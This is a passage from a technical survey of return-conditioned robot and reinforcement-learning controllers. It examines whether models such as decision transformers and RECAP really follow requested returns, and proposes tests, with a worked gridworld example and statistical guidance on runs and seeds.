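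The threshold makes about 30 per cent of the demonstrations positive in the initial training and about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts positive later. (The main text describes the initial threshold as the 30th percentile of predicted values, which doesn't match.) For folding T-shirts and shorts, where Amin and colleagues wanted more speed, only about 10 per cent of the data was positive. A human operator's corrections always count as positive, whatever the value network predicts.

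This design avoids some of the trouble with returns. Each task has plenty of positive examples by construction, so the user can't ask for something far outside the data, and there is no running total to subtract from. But Amin and colleagues retrain the value network on the recordings so far after each round of data collection, so the same word can mean better behaviour than it did in the previous round.

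The label also does not remove the effect of luck, whereas ESPER's averaged labels do. In the gambling task described earlier, the three actions have a negative average return, so a winning gamble that pays 1 looks better than average. With a threshold of zero, it would get the same positive label as the safe action.

In the reported results, adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on diverse laundry and espresso making. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry. In a stricter T-shirt test, where the collar had to face up, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

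These figures measure the whole training method, including new data and human corrections. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts isolates the label's effect better, because all the methods used the same robot data. RECAP had much higher throughput than both a method that gives better actions more weight in training and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is good evidence that the label helps a network learn from mixed data. In the 2026 conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues add that the deployed robot always receives the positive label, so the success rates come from a single setting of the input, much like a benchmark score at one high requested return.

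### Switching the label

RECAP omits the label from 30 per cent of training examples, so the network also learns what to do without one. This allows the user to exaggerate the label's effect. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of an action without the label and $\pi(a \mid +)$ its probability with the positive label, the adjusted probability is proportional to

$$\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid +)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta} .$$

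At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary labelled policy. If there are two actions and the label raises the probability of the better one from 0.2 to 0.4, setting $\beta = 2$ raises it further to 0.64. Amin and colleagues use values between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helps, and warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive. Changing $\beta$ gradually adjusts how strongly the label affects the policy, but no value of $\beta$ corresponds to a particular result.

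*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested switching directly on a robot that moves chess pieces. It used a simplified form of RECAP that marks every moment of a successful episode as positive and every moment of a failed one as negative.

| Label at run time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Negative | 24% |
| None | 26% |
| Positive | 30% |

The success rates are in the expected order, but the difference is small. A robot that treated "negative" as an instruction to fail could easily have succeeded far less than 24 per cent of the time. The labelling may explain this, because it marks movements in a failed attempt as negative even though most of them are probably fine. If so, an ideal learner would behave almost identically under both labels.

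The advantage-conditioned versions in this study reached 29 to 32 per cent, no better than the 32 per cent from cloning the demonstrations. Cloning after filtering the data reached 34 per cent. A value network that has memorised how an episode ended may predict the outcome from the start, which leaves little change for the advantage to measure. To address this, one of the versions used a value network that had never seen the episodes it labelled. *SimPT* (2026) identifies the same weakness in RECAP. It refined the labels and raised success in simulation from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent over 1,400 trials for each version, but chance could explain a gain this small.

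*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used five levels instead of two. A program tagged each demonstration from 1 to 5 according to the share of time it spent making progress towards the goal. Human judgements of the same episodes agreed moderately with the underlying scores, and the rank correlation was 0.53 for the version of the score that worked best for training.

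With tag 5 at run time, success rose from 57.4 to about 58.0 per cent for one robot model, from 5.1 to 8.8 per cent for another, and from 25.8 to 27.8 per cent for a third. The first gain is well within sampling error for 1,200 trials. For the third model, training only on the better half of the data beat the tags in every matched comparison. The main experiments ran the tagged models only at tag 5, so they don't show whether tag 2 would produce worse behaviour than tag 4.

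### Return-to-go as a prediction

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that displays its own estimate of its progress. Their robot model, *LM-X*, predicts the return-to-go instead of taking it from a user. One part of the network makes this prediction from the camera images and the instruction, using nearly the same reward as RECAP. The prediction then feeds into the parts that choose the next movements.

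On seven real tasks, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the true return-to-go and a mean squared error of 0.050 on a normalised scale. The two measures can give different results, just as ordering and calibration can. Battery insertion had the lowest correlation, 0.79, but also the lowest error, 0.011.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than it seems. The reward is −1 at every step, so the true return-to-go rises steadily throughout an episode, even one that ends in failure. Because Lou and colleagues calculate the correlation within each episode, a simple step counter would score a perfect 1.

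Lou and colleagues have better evidence from individual episodes. In one, the predicted value fell as soon as the robot abandoned an object without grasping it, which would not happen if the value only tracked elapsed time. But the value also fell when both grippers left the camera's view, so the network may partly be responding to whether the grippers are visible, as Lou and colleagues acknowledge.

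A number can predict a controller's return perfectly without working as an instruction, because a controller follows an instruction only if the return changes to match it. The controller in the earlier example that always works earns 10 in every episode. A network could predict this return without error, but a user who asked the controller for 2 would still get 10. Predictable behaviour may even be a sign that a controller does not respond to requests.

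*LM-X* could also be tested as a controller that takes requests, since its action network receives a return-to-go. An experimenter could replace the predicted value with a higher one and watch what the robot does. Lou and colleagues leave such interventions to future work and state that making a signal explicit doesn't guarantee that it causes the behaviour.

In a smaller study before the main training, failed episodes trained only the progress predictor, so the action network learned from successes alone. In successful episodes, the return-to-go only counts the steps left, so a higher value would mean "nearly finished". A user who raised it hoping for better performance might be disappointed, because the robot might start the last part of the task too early.

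In the same study, adding the progress predictor raised average success on five simulated tasks from 63.6 to 68.8 per cent, which is some evidence that predicting returns helps. The action network may have used the predicted number, or learning to predict progress may have improved the features that all parts of the network share. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

### A graded number or a coarse label

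A user can request any return, so there are many values to check. Yang and Zhang's sweep on hopper took roughly 1,000 episodes for every trained controller. A simulator can run that many quickly, but on a real task that takes ten minutes, such as some of Physical Intelligence's, a robot would need about a week of continuous work.

Testing a two-valued label requires only two settings. If a robot succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the positive label and 45 per cent with the negative one, about 16 runs with each label would usually be enough to detect the difference, and would take five or six hours in total. Smaller effects require many more runs. Telling 30 per cent from 24 per cent, as in the chess experiment, would take around 860 runs with each label.

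A successful test of the label would also establish less. It would show that "positive" produces better behaviour than "negative", which is a form of ordering, but calibration doesn't apply because neither word names an amount. Neither label lets a user ask the robot to fold laundry at half speed. Goals are the exception among these signals because they can be as specific as a position in a maze, and a single episode shows whether the robot reached it. But they only work when the user wants a particular end state and can describe it.

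## Which tests tell tracking from a surface dependence on the number?

A controller can earn the requested return for reasons largely unrelated to the request. It may earn that amount whatever return is requested, it may have learned which recorded agent usually earned it, or it may be using the number to measure time. Each test in the table rules out one such explanation.

| Test | Explanation it excludes | Result that counts against tracking | Published? |
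|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of requests beside a constant controller and a clone | The controller earns that return whatever the request | The curve is no closer to the diagonal than the clone's flat line | Yes, but rarely with a matched clone |
| Retraining with returns shuffled among episodes | The network reacts to any number, whatever it meant in training | The curve rises just as steeply after shuffling | No |
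| Shifting all return tokens on a fixed history | The network responds to past rewards or states | The actions stay the same, or change without changing the return | Only as a training step |
| Changing the request in mid-episode | The request sets a behaviour at the start, and the history then sustains it | The rest of the episode stays the same | Only for gradual changes |
| Changing the time left separately from the request | The number acts as a clock | Behaviour follows the time and not the return | No |
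| Holding out a band of returns | The network copies recordings that carry that label | Returns jump to the edges of the band | Mainly at the top of the range |
| A task where luck and skill are separable | Chance caused the match or the miss | Choices differ from the ideal controller's | Yes |
| A measure of behaviour other than reward | Low returns come from failures | Low requests lead to falls or random movement | Yes |
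| An internal change with a predicted effect | A side effect of the number moves the behaviour | Behaviour moves by some other amount | Only for single choices |

### The behaviour-cloning control

Unlike the constant controller, which is a calculation, a behaviour-cloning control is a trained network. It shows what behaviour the same recordings produce without the return as an input. For a fair comparison, the clone should have the same design as the controller. *UniMASK* (2022) met this condition by training a decision transformer without its return-to-go input. The clone meets requests close to its own average return, so those requests are a weak test of the controller.

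Pei and colleagues compared a decision transformer with a behaviour clone on EpiCare, the simulated treatment benchmark. They requested 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest recorded return and ran 1,000 episodes. The decision transformer's results differed only slightly from the clone's at both requests.

A flat curve can also come from the data. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that return-conditioned policies learned few distinct behaviours on one group of datasets, and attributed this to how little the recorded returns varied. Every sweep should therefore be shown with a histogram of the recorded returns.

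*Decision Transformer Pocket*, a small demonstration with a short Hugging Face model page and no paper, compares a decision transformer with a clone on an easy task. In a corridor, a nearby object gives a reward of 0.4 and a treasure gives 1.0. To reach the treasure, the controller has to move away from the nearby object, fetch a key and go through a door. After training on 4,000 episodes of mixed quality, the decision transformer collected the requested reward in all 300 episodes at each request. The clone did so in 33.3 per cent of episodes when the request was 0.4 and 66.7 per cent when it was 1.0.

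The clone has 595 parameters and the decision transformer has 18,371, so this isn't a clean comparison of designs. The main conclusion still holds, though, because a clone of any size behaves the same way at both requests. Its two success rates therefore can't add up to more than 100 per cent, while the decision transformer's add up to 200 per cent.

The test used three starting positions, and the clone's results suggest that it always took the nearby reward from one and the treasure from the other two. If the corridor and both networks are deterministic, the 300 episodes are only three distinct episodes, each repeated a hundred times. The two requests also match the only two rewards, so the network may simply have learned one routine for each.

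### Retraining with shuffled returns

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. It retrained networks on permuted labels and compared the highlights with those for the original networks. A method that produces the same highlights for both can't explain anything the original network learned from its labels.

The same idea works for returns. The experimenter gives each recorded episode the return $R'$ of another episode and recalculates its returns-to-go as

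$$\hat R'_t = R' - (r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1}) .$$

The states, actions and rewards stay the same. The returns-to-go are exactly those that the run-time loop would produce if a user requested $R'$ and the controller behaved as recorded. In effect, the network trains on examples of a controller whose actions don't depend on the requested return, so the network's own curve should be flat. If the curve still rises, the slope doesn't come from the recorded link between returns and actions.

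Returns also depend on circumstances, because an episode that starts near the goal tends to earn more. Shuffling across all episodes would break that link too, so the experimenter should shuffle only among comparable episodes, such as those with the same start. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that shuffling within groups is only approximately valid and that the result depends on the grouping. It therefore checked its own shuffled control by measuring how much of an injected signal the control could detect.

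A shuffled control may not give a neutral result either. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how agents use outcomes, shuffled training labels within 192 blocks and refitted its model five times. Two of its measures changed sign instead of falling to zero. An experimenter should run the sweep on the shuffled network instead of assuming it will be flat.

Shuffling the returns is also different from removing them. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) argues that the only certain way to stop a model from using an input is to remove it. With continuous rewards, nearly every episode has its own return, so a network could memorise the shuffled returns as identifiers for episodes. This is a realistic worry, since the networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* fitted over 95 per cent of randomly labelled training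 images. The clone receives no returns to memorise, which is a good reason to train both controls. Nobody seems to have published shuffled-return training for a decision transformer.

### Changing the request while the history stays fixed

Yang and Zhang shift all the return tokens during training, as do Nguyen and colleagues. The same shift can be used as a test. If the action changes, past rewards and states cannot explain it, because the shift leaves them unchanged.

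The new action may still earn no more than the old one. If the simulator can restore a saved state, the experimenter can finish the episode from that state under each requested return and compare the returns achieved.

Changing the return-to-go in mid-episode is a stronger test. Suppose a running robot has 500 steps left and a return-to-go of 3,000, and the experimenter lowers every return-to-go in the context by 1,500. A tracking controller should earn about 1,500 over the remaining steps. A controller that settled into a gait at the start and follows its own history would earn about 3,000. Lowering only the latest return-to-go would be a mistake, because the context would then imply an extra reward of 1,500 in a single step.

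The closest published evidence is the return-to-go plots by Tanaka and colleagues, in which only RADT slowed down near zero. In those runs, the return-to-go fell gradually while the robot's state and the time also changed. Changing the return-to-go abruptly while keeping the history fixed would isolate its effect.

An experimenter can separate the desired return from time only in a task where the two can differ, unlike the CartPole task of Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the experimenter can then change the horizon while holding the desired return fixed. With a decision transformer, the experimenter has to change how long it takes to earn a given return.

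### Holding out a band of returns

Pei and colleagues tested requests at the top of the range by removing the best episodes before training. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly changed the return labels to test whether a request for 1 just made its model for a four-legged robot copy the recordings with that label. The model normally trained on returns scaled from 0 to 1. With the labels rescaled to run from 0.07 to 0.68, a request for 1 still raised the reward above that of unconditioned behaviour, and performance was close to the original model's.

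The model can't have copied recordings labelled 1, because there were none. But a model that produces its highest-scoring behaviour for every high number would also pass, so the result is weak evidence of calibration. A gap in the middle of the range is more informative, because that behaviour would overshoot the requested return.

The walker2d medium-expert recordings have such a gap by accident, and controllers mostly failed to produce the returns inside it. *Waypoint Transformer* suggests that training more often on rare returns might help. An experimenter who creates the gap deliberately can also train a second network on the full data. If only the network trained with the gap fails to produce those returns, the missing recordings are the likely cause.

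The return-to-go falls during an episode, so an episode that earns 8,000 passes through a return-to-go of 5,000 on the way. Removing every episode with a return of 5,000 therefore removes that number only from the start of episodes. The experimenter should check how often the remaining episodes have a similar return-to-go at a similar time.

### Luck, other behaviour and internal changes

The luck test compares the network's choices with the ideal controller's, so it needs a task as small as the gambling example, where an experimenter can count the matching recordings.

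A test of behaviour needs a measure that the return doesn't already determine. Pei and colleagues counted adverse events on EpiCare. Relative to the clone, their controller had 52 per cent fewer adverse events and a 22 per cent higher return at the moderate request, and 40 per cent fewer adverse events and a 65 per cent higher return at the aggressive one. Adverse events lower the return, so the measure isn't fully independent. But the aggressive request produced both a higher return and about a quarter more adverse events than the moderate one, which suggests a real change in treatment style. A controller that met the lower request by treating patients badly would have more adverse events at the moderate request than at the aggressive one.

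Bloom's patching experiments on MemoryDT measured a single choice between left and right. A stricter test would predict the return of whole episodes. At each step, the experimenter runs the network on the same history with requests $z$ and $z'$, and records how the component that seems to carry the request differs between them. Adding a fraction $\alpha$ of that difference during a run at $z$ should then give an average return of

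$$J(z) + \alpha\,\big(J(z') - J(z)\big),$$

if the component carries the whole request and behaviour changes in proportion to it. A random change of the same size is a useful control. If it moves the return just as much, the component isn't special.

### A gridworld with rewards of 0.4 and 1.0

A task similar to the corridor in *Decision Transformer Pocket* illustrates the predictions. The controller starts two squares from a junction. A coin worth 0.4 lies two squares past the junction on one side, and a treasure worth 1.0 lies eight squares past it on the other. Taking either one ends the episode. The sides vary between episodes, so the network has to use the objects' positions. There are no other rewards, so the return-to-go equals the request throughout.

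Two agents each record 1,000 episodes. They can walk or hop, and both movements cover the same distance. One agent always walks, and takes the coin in 90 per cent of its episodes and the treasure in the rest. The other always hops, and takes the treasure in 90 per cent of its episodes and the coin in the rest.

A network could learn at least three different things from these recordings:

- **Tracking.** It goes to the object that pays the requested amount.
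- **Imitating an agent.** It works out which agent to copy, then makes that agent's usual choices. Before it has any history, a request for 0.4 suggests the walker and a request for 1.0 suggests the hopper.
- **Using a clock.** It takes the number as the length of the episode. The coin is four steps from the start and the treasure is ten, so 0.4 means four steps and 1.0 means ten. It heads for the object it can reach in that time.

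A clone of both agents would earn an average return of 0.7 at either request. The next table shows the expected results for the three models. Values are average returns unless the row lists another measure.

| Test | Tracking | Imitates an agent | Uses a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests of 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.46 and 0.94 | 0.4 and 1.0 |
| The same, after retraining on shuffled returns | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
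| Two forced walking steps at 0.4, then a change to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Chance of turning to the treasure when all return tokens shift from 0.4 to 1.0, on a recorded walking history | 0 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 1 |
| Coin and treasure swap distances, requests of 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.46 and 0.94 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Steps taken after the swap | 10 and 4 | 9.4 and 4.6 | 4 and 10 |
| Retraining with a lottery tile, request of 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
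| Rise in return when the signal for 1.0 replaces the signal for 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The ordinary sweep barely distinguishes the models, although only one of them responds to the return itself. At a request of 1.0, the imitator averages $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$, which most people would accept as good tracking.

Two walking steps are enough to distinguish the imitator from the tracking model. Only one agent walks, so the history now outweighs the requested return, and the imitator takes the coin nine times out of ten. The tracking model can learn to do better from the recordings, because the walker reached the treasure in 100 episodes. The imitator also fails when the return tokens are shifted, for the same reason.

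The clock model passes both of these tests but fails when the objects swap distances. The unfamiliar layout is unlikely to explain this failure, because it could make a network do badly but would hardly make it choose the wrong object at both requests. The clock model's episodes also stay at four and ten steps, which confirms the clock explanation.

Shuffling gives the same result for all three models, because each learned from the recordings how to use the number. Shuffling would detect a network that turned towards the treasure for any large input.

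In the lottery version, half of the recorded trips to the treasure go instead to a tile at the same distance, which gives a reward of 1.0 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Of the recordings with a return of 1.0, one in eleven went to the tile. Given a target of 1.0, a network that fits the recordings perfectly therefore goes to the tile one time in eleven and averages 0.92, so only a result below 0.92 would suggest a fault in the network.

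With only two rewards, there is no middle range of returns to hold out. If the environment instead had ten coins worth 0.1 each and an exit, an experimenter could remove the episodes that collected five or six coins and then request a return of 0.5. A model that tracks the request should leave with five coins, while one that copies the nearest recorded episodes would leave with four.

### How many runs and seeds

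Suppose a controller on the gridworld averages 0.94 over 30 runs at a request of 1.0, and its returns have a standard deviation of 0.18, which is the imitator's true value. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.033 .$$

A 95 per cent interval extends about 2.05 standard errors on each side, from 0.87 to 1.01. It includes 1.0, so the average alone isn't enough to distinguish this controller from one that tracks perfectly.

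Counting outcomes works better here. A perfect tracker never takes the coin at a request of 1.0, while the imitator has only about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding it in 30 consecutive runs. Choosing a better test helps far more than adding runs. After two forced walking steps, the imitator has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the treasure three times in a row, so three such runs are nearly enough to rule it out.

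Repeated runs of one trained network describe only that network, so a claim about a method needs several networks trained with different random seeds. Tanaka and colleagues trained only three for each method. On walker2d medium, the decision transformer's error was 23.6, with a standard error of 5.7 across seeds. With three seeds, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or about 25 points, on each side. The constant controller's error of 28.6 is well inside that interval.

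If the seeds varied by the same amount, five of them would narrow the interval to about 12 points on each side, and ten to about 7. Thirty runs per request and five seeds, as in the sweep by Yang and Zhang, are therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about a method. Where results vary as much between seeds as they did on walker2d medium, ten seeds would be safer, as Nguyen and colleagues used to test DT-Concat. The clone and the shuffled network need as many seeds as the controller, because a difference between two averages is less certain than either average.
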